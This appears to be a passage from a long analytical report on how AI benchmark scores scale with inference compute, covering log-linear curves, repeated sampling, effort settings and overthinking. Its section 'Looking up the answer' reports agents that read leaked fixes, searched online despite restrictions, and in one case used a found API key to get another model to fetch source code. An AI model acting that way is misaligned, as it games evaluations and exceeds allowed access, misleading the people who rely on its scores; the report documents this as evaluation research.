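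Telling models whether each answer was right made the biggest difference on HLE. Scores there rose by 25 points from the first submission to the best one with this feedback, and by nine points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16 and 13 points, and on the other three benchmarks the effect of feedback was too small to distinguish from chance. Models typically needed a dozen submissions to get most of the benefit on HLE, so their best scores with feedback are not comparable to scores from a single answer. McFadyen and colleagues similarly caution that open-ended expert questions seldom come with a checker outside a test.

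### Where the curves level off

The study counts a curve as having levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, which is equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Every model kept improving on HLE beyond the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six had levelled off before five million. SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern by age or company. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 because it got stuck and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

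HealthBench is an exception to nearly all the other results. All six models reached their plateau within 16,000 tokens, and a budget over 600 times larger added a third of a point. McFadyen and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the medical knowledge, the grader fails to recognise better answers, or the test set-up does not suit this kind of question.

How the runs ended helps explain the flat stretches. Without feedback, every HealthBench run stopped before using its ten million tokens because the model kept submitting the same answer. Repetition also ended more than nine in ten of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. A flat line out to ten million tokens therefore means that the model ran out of new answers much sooner. TerminalBench differs here too, since about a third of its runs without feedback used the whole budget.

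A plateau can also result from the method used to spend compute. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks by several methods. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, choosing the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop of writing, getting feedback and revising solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the loop came close to 100%, but separate attempts and reasoning without feedback had both levelled off well below that. Someone who had tested only those two methods would have wrongly concluded that the model could do no better.

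### What newer models do with a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to do so.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes The Last Ones because it is a single task. According to the fitted trends, the chance that a task of average difficulty is within reach rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the Cyber CTFs and less than four on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Token efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the Cyber CTFs and about half as many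 on HealthBench, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or HLE.

By Ord's criteria, these results show higher final scores more often than steeper slopes. On most of the benchmarks, newer models scored clearly higher at the largest budget. A constant-factor reduction in compute would not explain this if the older models had already levelled off, as they had on FrontierMath. A newer model has a steeper slope if it gains more per tenfold increase in budget once it has begun to solve tasks. Among the six main models, the newer one had the steeper slope in 12 of the 15 possible pairs on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The same was true of nearly all pairs of the ten models tested on the Cyber CTFs. But the counts on SWE-Bench Pro, HLE and HealthBench were nine, eight and seven out of 15, about what chance would give. On HealthBench the curves mostly just shifted to the left, so newer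 models needed less compute but reached nearly the same final score.

AISI's statement that newer models gain more from extra compute is therefore well supported for agents working on long tasks and for hard mathematics, but poorly supported elsewhere. AISI also reports in its summary that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped published results for many models by half-year of release and found no consistent trend in the slopes. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, because he measured the gain per additional token. A model that keeps improving over ten times as many tokens can gain less per token while gaining just as much per tenfold increase. As in AISI's results, the number of tokens at which scores peaked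 generally grew over time, and newer models did not have consistently steeper curves on HLE, which appears in both analyses.

Training compute also affects the slope. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token, but the smaller one gained more on an easier benchmark. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues' earlier *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* tested nine models from the first years of reasoning models and found that inference compute helped less as problems became harder. Much of the later progress has nevertheless come on harder problems, with reach growing mainly on the harder tasks in the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

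### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to compare ten runs sharing a token budget with one run given the whole budget. They counted a task as solved by the ten runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run at the full budget | Ten runs sharing it | Budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
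| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

HealthBench and HLE require a written answer and give the model no tools, so even a short run can produce an answer. On the other three benchmarks, the model works in a computing environment, running commands and building on the results. A run with a tenth of the budget may stop before it has anything to submit, and parallel scaling helps only once each run has enough tokens to make progress. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse when the budget was split across ten runs than when it was spent on one.

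The gain on HealthBench is probably smaller than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues checked its grader, a language model, against two stronger ones. On answers where the stronger graders agreed, about a third of its scores were off by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. The scores were too high as often as too low, so the researchers conclude that the errors cancel out. That holds for an average, but picking the best of ten scores from any imperfect grader favours answers that were scored too high. The HLE result is firmer, because its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

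### How straight are the lines?

No percentage score can follow a straight line forever, since it would pass 100% at one end and drop below zero at the other. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is compute, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. With a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and B at about 0.6, the score rises from 20% to 80% as compute grows a hundredfold, as in the o1 chart. The curve gains about 35 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, 22 at a score of 80% and seven at 95%. Given only a few scattered data points between 20% and 80%, few people could tell the curve from a straight line, but the difference is clear beyond that range. At 4.6 times the compute needed for 80%, a straight line through the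 20% and 80% points reaches 100%, while the S-curve reaches 91%.

*EdgeBench* (2026) fitted a curve of this type to agents working on 134 tasks, using elapsed time instead of compute. The curve matched the average for each of six task families well, although individual tasks followed very different paths. The ceiling in such a fit need not be 100%, and it is hard to estimate from scores below it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same difficulty with training compute. A straight line and an S-curve fit the data about equally well over the fitted range, and neither was consistently better at predicting later scores.

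Scaling is thus roughly log-linear over the range of budgets in which a given model is still solving new tasks on a given benchmark. That range varies widely in AISI's results. Every model's HealthBench curve had flattened well before a million tokens, while no model's TerminalBench curve had begun to flatten by ten million. The slope also varies. The o1 chart rises by 30 points per tenfold increase, while AISI's averages above typical budgets range from 0.1 to 12 points.

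How much the flattening near the top of the curve matters depends partly on the unit of measurement. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, and suggests counting how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. On the S-curve above, when the score is already 95%, a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer than four points but removes about three quarters of the remaining errors. This holds only if the ceiling is 100%. If a model levels off at 60%, more compute doesn't remove the remaining errors, so the curve is flat in either unit.

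## Why are the curves smooth when single tasks are solved abruptly?

Six of the seven benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested average results across at least a dozen tasks, and a model's results on any one task can look nothing like the average. Repeated attempts are the simplest case because a short formula describes them.

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and a checker recognises a correct answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

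coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, coverage is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000. With attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curve stays close to zero, then climbs and levels off. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, and that factor is nearly the same for every task with a small p. A harder task has the same curve shifted to the right.

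A benchmark averages many such curves, and the result depends on how p varies across tasks. The table compares the single task with two invented benchmarks. In one, p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 0.00001, so each of the five tenfold ranges contains a fifth of the tasks. In the other, half the tasks have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.00001.

| Attempts | One task (p = 0.001) | Benchmark with an even spread | Benchmark with two clusters |
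|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 25% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 84% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98% | 82% |

With the even spread, each tenfold increase in attempts after the first few adds about 20 points. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. Multiplying k by ten lowers that boundary by one power of ten, which adds another fifth of the tasks. If difficulty covered ten powers of ten instead of five, each step would add 10 points. No individual task follows a straight line, so the line comes from the spread of difficulty. With two clusters, the same formula produces a long plateau and then a second climb.

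METR notes that a score can mean the share of tasks completed or the probability of completing a single task. The difference matters when a model gets more than one attempt at each task. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 50% on one attempt, and ten attempts raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to 99.9%. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also scores 50%, but more attempts don't help it solve any others.

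### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made curves of this kind familiar. The researchers drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from each model and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. For many of the models, the share of problems solved rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several powers of ten.

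These figures assume a perfect checker. When a small Llama model's attempts at each mathematics problem increased from 100 to 10,000, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the researchers had to pick one answer by voting or with a scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model produced correct answers to nearly every problem, but for many problems they were too rare for either method to find.

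The eight models of the Pythia family scored zero on the programming problems even after 10,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can help models this weak, since it raised the score of one with only 160 million parameters from 0.27% to 57% on the mathematics problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The programming result is the closest thing in the experiments to a missing ability, but 10,000 failures in a row would also be unsurprising if each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of success. The test therefore cannot show whether the ability is absent or extremely rare.

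In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a puzzle in these results. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. The researchers confirmed both patterns in the same data, which came from Pythia's answers to 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests.

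A simple case shows how both can be true. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on an ordinary scale, the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

That is 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. A single problem with p = 0.5 already has a failure rate of 0.1% after ten. The easy problems drop out of the average almost at once, and what remains is a shrinking group of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general rule: for large k, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). (They worked with the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

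The benchmark with an even logarithmic spread does not meet that condition, because none of its tasks has a p below 0.00001. Its failure rate is still 2% after 100,000 attempts but under one in a million after a million attempts. Something similar happened with one small Llama model in the harmful-request data. The attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate, and it fell faster than any power law.

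Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks might have such a convenient spread for two reasons. Designers include problems of varied difficulty and leave out those that are far too easy or too hard, and researchers pay more attention to results that form a tidy pattern. If so, the line is straight partly because of how people build and choose tests. The spread of tasks also helps explain why Ord, in the essay for Forethought, could not tell from the shape of o1's curve whether the model was doing more than brute force, since a suitable spread will straighten the average in either case.

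### One long run

The coverage formula does not apply to serial scaling, where a larger budget extends one attempt instead of adding new ones. On a pass-or-fail task, each run's score steps from 0 to 1 when it succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues' curves for these tasks average the steps over many runs, so the height at a given budget is the share of runs that have succeeded within it. A straight line on a logarithmic token axis means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same share of successful runs.

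The average curve could be smooth even if every task were alike, provided that runs at the same task varied enormously in length. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined two sets of agent tasks and found that the logarithm of the tokens needed varied little between runs at any one task, although the average success rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget. A single task's curve is therefore a narrow S. In an invented example where the tokens needed for a task typically differ from the median by a factor of two in either direction, the success rate goes from 10% to 90% over about a sixfold increase in budget, compared with 22-fold for independent attempts.

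Two other papers report similar thresholds. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) capped the number of tokens a model could generate and found that accuracy was near zero below the length a solution needs, rose sharply around that length and then levelled off. It suggests reading the curve as the probability that a solution fits within the cap. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that Google's Gemini used on puzzles with a known best plan. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of that plan. Beyond a certain plan length, it went from perfect results to complete failure, and its failed attempts were often nearly as long as the longest it ever generated. At 47 tokens a step, a 100-step plan takes 4,700 tokens and a 120-step plan takes 5,640, so a cap of 5,000 would allow only the shorter plan.

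### Why tasks need such different budgets

Part of the spread in token requirements comes from how much work each task involves. In AISI's comparison of token use with human working time, the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task grew as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

This is enough to produce the slopes on real charts. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take a human between one minute and 40 hours, a range of 2,400 to one, or 3.4 powers of ten, and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 1.0, the token requirements cover the same range, and the average score rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in budget. With an exponent of 0.7, the requirements cover 2.4 powers of ten, and the score rises by about 42 points per tenfold increase.

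AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Taken literally, this is much steeper than the fitted exponents, which imply that an hour's work takes 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, not a thousand times as many. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours, needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens. But a model working on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. AISI acknowledges that tasks vary significantly around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The fit also leaves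 out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may need unusually many tokens for their length.

Redwood Research expects the roughly proportional relationship to hold only up to a task length that depends on the model. Past that length, it suggests, a model might need eight times the compute to handle a task twice as long, even when answers are easy to check. This is an estimate, not a measurement, but it would mean that a task can need a lot of compute either because it is long or because it is near the limit of what the model can do.

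An experiment with problems of adjustable size helps to separate the two. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500 elements, with 100 problems of each size. Accuracy fell approximately exponentially with size:

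accuracy ≈ floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of elements, "start" is the fitted accuracy at n = 0, and the floor is the accuracy on very large problems, which for some yes-or-no questions is 50%, the same as guessing. The scale ν determines how quickly accuracy declines. For addition, it was about 26 numbers in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. It grew as the parameter count to the power of 0.69, so doubling a model's size increased ν by about 61%.

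If a model had the same small chance of a mistake at every number, p would decline exponentially as problems got longer. On that reading, the smallest model makes a mistake about once in 26 numbers and the largest about once in 364. This would also explain how values of p could be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale without anyone designing it, because each additional number would multiply p by the same factor and the problems are spread evenly by size. At the smallest model's rate of decline, ignoring any floor, p would reach one in 100,000 at about 300 numbers, but the experiment had only 100 problems of each size and could not measure probabilities anywhere near that low.

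Larger problems also took more tokens. On the task of finding an item by its position, the length of correct answers grew in proportion to problem size raised to a power between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made answers about 43% to 48% longer. Larger models solved larger problems, but there was no strong evidence that they used fewer tokens. These results come from four simple tasks and one family of models, which DeepSeek made by training existing models to imitate its R1. The exponents may well differ for the open-ended work in AISI's data.

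### A threshold inside a smooth average

A benchmark curve can be smooth even if one important ability appears within a narrow range of compute budgets. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a task that goes from never solved to always solved adds only one point to the score, even if it matters more than the other 99 together.

Smooth training curves are also made up of abrupt steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how well models predicted individual tokens across more than 100 training runs. The error on a typical token stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then stayed low. The total error still declined smoothly because the drops came at different times, with many early and progressively fewer later. When the researchers repeated a run with a different random starting point, the error on the same tokens dropped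 at about the same stage.

None of this supports the missing-piece argument, in which a large share of tasks have a p near zero because they all need the same missing ability, and supplying it raises p on all of them, so that many become solvable together. When thresholds are independent and spread over many powers of ten, the overall score rises gradually even though each task is solved suddenly. The benchmark with two clusters is closer to what we would expect if the argument were right, since half its tasks become solvable over the same range of budgets. Anyone who stopped testing it at 1,000 attempts would see a plateau at 50% and might mistake it for the model's limit. Scores could in principle also climb again after a plateau like the one on HealthBench, which AISI tracked to over 600 times the usual budget, but nothing in the data suggests that they would.

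Each smooth curve also describes only one model. Its smoothness reflects how the budget that model needs varies from task to task, and a new model can change all of those budgets at once. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve tasks that earlier ones could not, and that it is hard to predict which tasks those will be.

### Do large projects average out?

Someone might reply that real work rarely consists of one isolated task. A software product or a scientific study involves hundreds of small tasks, so perhaps performance on a whole project improves as smoothly as a benchmark score.

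Whether the benefit of using a model follows its average score depends on how the parts of the work combine. It does for a company that uses a model to answer 10,000 customer questions, because each correct answer helps regardless of the others. A project in which every part has to work benefits only if the model gets all the parts right. An example is a set of projects with ten parts each, where the difficulty of each part is drawn independently from the benchmark with an even spread of difficulties.

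| Attempts at each part | Average share of parts solved | Projects with all ten parts solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 82% |

The share of parts solved rises steadily, but almost no project is complete until the share is above 65%, and most are complete two steps later. The change is even sharper for any particular project, because it succeeds only when its hardest part is solved. The effect grows with the number of parts. With 100 parts, only about 13% of projects would be complete even if each part had a 98% success rate.

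People can restore much of the smoothness by doing the parts of a project that the model cannot. If engineers finish those parts, the labour they save follows the average share of a project that the model completes, not the share of projects it completes entirely. Most organisations now use AI models this way, which is a good reason to expect gradual effects in ordinary work. That reason is weaker for projects that nobody can complete by hand, or for an attacker who lacks the skills to do the remaining parts.

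*EdgeBench* provides a direct test, since its 134 tasks are the size of small projects. The human experts who recorded their effort needed 57 hours per task on average. ByteDance, which built the benchmark, ran each of five models three times on every task, for 12 hours per run, and tracked the best score so far, with partial credit. Scores rose steadily on some tasks, while on others they stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. As the researchers averaged over more tasks, an S-curve fitted the result more closely. A project of this size contains many smaller steps, but often too few independent ones to make its own curve smooth.

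*EdgeBench* proposes that the curves are smooth because the parts of a task depend on each other. In its model, completing one part makes related parts easier. If every part helps every other equally, and x is the share completed, then progress per unit of logarithmic time is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest halfway through, and slow again when few parts remain. Independent tasks with a suitable spread of difficulty would produce the same kind of S-curve, so the average is not enough to tell which mechanism is at work. Within a single project, however, independent parts would be completed one by one over a wide range of budgets, while parts that depend on each other tend to be completed in bursts, after the agent gets past whatever was holding it up. A firm running a hundred unrelated projects would see its total output grow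 smoothly, even though each project's team could make little progress for weeks and then a lot in a day.

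## Does more thinking always help?

A model's average score can rise at a higher effort setting even if it fails some tasks it solved at a lower one. If the higher setting only added deliberation, the model should still solve all of those tasks and more. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested this with eight models, including the three sizes of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling. At several effort settings, the models attempted 30 AIME problems, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, 89 TerminalBench tasks and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

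Average scores mostly rose with effort. GPT-5.6 Luna got 76% of its AIME answers right at low effort and 97% at extra high, its top setting in the study. But models also failed some tasks that they had solved with less effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it solved 21 new ones but failed all four attempts at five it had solved before. On TerminalBench, every model failed at its highest setting on at least one task that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks at extra high but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

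### Losses and luck

Luck could explain most of these losses. On the two agent benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, each model attempted each task only once at each setting. If higher effort raises the chance of solving a task from 50% to 70%, a single run at each setting will still show a success at low effort and a failure at high effort 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). Sol's eight losses and five gains are weak evidence of harm, since two equally good settings would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

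Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in repeated runs. The makers of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, had published four runs per task at each setting for five of the same models. A task counted as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven between the high and extra high settings. Even if the chance of success per run rises from 20% to 30%, a task will still count as lost 14% of the time by luck. Sun and colleagues write in a footnote that the reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance", so they do not present them as systematic decreases.

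In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested models on 25 hard problems from real software projects. Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at extra high, while Claude Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16. Sonnet 5's step from low to high gained seven tasks and lost none, which would rarely happen by chance. Most of the other differences were unreliable. When Weinberger and Hozez reran tasks that a model had solved at one setting but not another, none of Opus 5's differences reappeared, and Sonnet 5 solved six of its ten such tasks at both settings.

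Some losses also come from limits the testers set. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, all six timeouts and all four empty answers occurred at high or extra high effort. SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rule, which Sun and colleagues followed, fails any run that costs more than $5, even if its solution works. Such a loss shows that the model took too long or spent too much, but not that it reasoned to a worse answer.

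Random variation is consistent with the view of deliberation as a quantity, because that view predicts how the chance of success changes with compute, not the outcome of a single run. It would count against the view if models repeatedly failed at high effort on tasks they reliably solved at low effort. Neither study found this more often than chance would explain.

### How much thinking does "max" add?

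An effort setting is also a poor measure of how much thinking a model does. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested coding agents for the Ruby on Rails project, which maintains a popular website framework. The agents had to add 20 features to an existing application, with three runs per feature. The table compares each model's default setting with the highest one tested.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per step at the highest setting, relative to default | Solved at default | Solved at highest |
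|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 3 to 8 times | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 3 to 8 times | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 3 to 8 times | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 times | 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.25 times | 15% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.03 times | 28% | 23% |

The gains are about what log-linear returns would predict. On a line that rises 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, three to eight times as much reasoning adds 10 to 18 points, 1.6 times as much adds four, and 3% more adds about a quarter of a point. Gemini's decline amounts to three runs out of 60, on features that it had solved in only two of three attempts before. It can hardly be a result of thinking more, because Gemini barely did. (The comparison is rough, since agents can also take more steps. Luna went from 19 steps per run to 90.)

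Claude Fable 5.1 fits the pattern less well. Its runs took about twice as long and cost twice as much at the maximum setting, but it solved 32% at both settings and failed the same features on the same checks. With only 60 runs per setting, a gain of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

### Looking up the answer

Higher effort can change what an agent does, which is a more serious problem for the view of deliberation as a quantity. In SWE-Bench Pro's original test environment, the agent could read the project's full history, which sometimes included the later change that fixed the problem. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high. Sun and colleagues then deleted the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the models again. Sol still tried to find a solution online on 9% of tasks at low effort and on 68% at extra high.

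Much of the benefit of higher effort disappeared in the cleaned environment, where the models could not read the fix. Averaged over the eight models, the gain from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest fell from 26 percentage points to eight. Sol's gain fell from 16 points to zero, and Sonnet 5 went from gaining 25 points to losing seven. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figure for any one model is unreliable, but all eight scored lower at their highest setting than they had when they could read the fix.

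Kryukov and colleagues found a more elaborate case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash initially succeeded in seven of 60 runs at its default setting and 22 at maximum. In 22 of the maximum-effort runs, it had found the key that connected the agent to its own model and used it to have another model search the web for the application's source code. Those runs accounted for 14 of its 22 successes at maximum. After the testers blocked access to the key, it succeeded in seven runs at default and ten at maximum.

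Treating effort as an amount of deliberation assumes that a higher setting produces more of the same activity. That assumption fails if an agent starts looking for the answer key, because its score then depends on whether the answer is available. In that case, we can learn little about deliberation from the slope of score against effort, even if the curve is smooth.

Even legitimate extra work may not be useful. On TerminalBench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 without changing the result. Weinberger and Hozez found that prompting six open models to think very deeply made them write about 2.2 times as much reasoning, but the typical run contained no more hypotheses or checks.

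### Chains that go wrong

A longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing to make two older open models think for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28% at 500 tokens to 56% at 12,000, then fell to 55% at 16,000. On a separate set of math problems, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

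The final drop in accuracy amounts to only about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that thinking beyond about 7,000 tokens does more harm than good, based on counts of changed answers. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. On 60 problems, this would lower accuracy by 30 points, but the accuracy they report rises by one point over that range. The accuracy curve is better evidence, and it shows a plateau with perhaps a slight decline.

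In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took models that answer questions about images, interrupted each chain of reasoning after every step, and made the model answer immediately. If each chain had stopped at its first correct answer, accuracy would have been nearly ten percentage points higher on average than when the models finished. No real system could use this rule, because it requires the answer key. Lucky guesses can also inflate the gain, since a chain cut in 20 places gets 20 chances to guess. Caldarella and colleagues argue that lucky guesses should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet models abandoned correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Guessing is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the ten points are still an upper limit on what better stopping could gain. Simply stopping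 earlier removed up to half of the wasted reasoning but did not reduce the number of correct answers that the models abandoned.

Longer reasoning does the clearest harm on tasks that researchers designed to mislead models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a question that also included irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered immediately, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, several models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the fruit questions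 as it reasoned longer, and longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests.

Some of the evidence is harder to interpret because a model may reason at length when it has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to think, drew five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. On the fruit questions with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for nearly every model in this comparison, but directly asking for more reasoning had mixed effects. This suggests that, at least on the puzzles, answers are often long because the model has already gone wrong.

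In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models only slightly newer than Gema's, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages to 11 benchmarks. With these distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer on every benchmark they examined for this effect, while results without distractors were mixed. Tests of models from late 2026 have used other tasks, and in most of these tests higher effort raised the average score.

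Longer reasoning can still make a recent model less accurate. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests physical reasoning by showing models seven images from inside a piece of apparatus and asking what someone outside did to it at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. Between low and high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 15.5% to 8%, while the score of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, rose from 59.5% to 74%. On 200 questions, Gemini's fall is larger than chance would usually produce.

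Lin and colleagues suggest that a model on high effort may notice more details, misread some of them and carry the mistakes forward. But if mistakes occurred independently at each step, scores would fall much faster than they do. In the main comparison, Gemini answered 60.5% of one-step questions and 21.5% of six-step questions correctly, while six independent steps at 60.5% each would give about 5%. The mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions, probably those involving apparatus that the model misunderstands from the start.

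Two experiments suggest that developers can reduce the damage. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) had small models keep only the question, their first line of reasoning and the shortest later one in working memory. They chose the shortest because flawed reasoning tends to run long. Accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of reasoning lengths and was higher than the best result from budget forcing. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model both for correct answers and for picking out the useful information in its prompt. With random documents in the prompt, its average score rose from 36 to 56, compared with 38 when they rewarded only correct answers.

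Errors that build up in long chains therefore limit how much deliberation is useful. Deliberation is still an adjustable quantity, just as a medicine can have a best dose, and the best amount depends on the task and the model's training. The fruit questions are an exception, because the best amount of thinking was none. If much useful work were like that, deliberation would not be an adjustable ingredient of ability for that work. So far the examples are mostly trivial questions with distractions added on purpose.

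### Checking the work

The third explanation is that the model has no way to check its progress. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts that can be evaluated reliably. Otherwise it may only amplify mistakes. This would help explain why AISI's feedback on wrong answers raised HLE scores so much, and perhaps why the HealthBench curves flattened so early.

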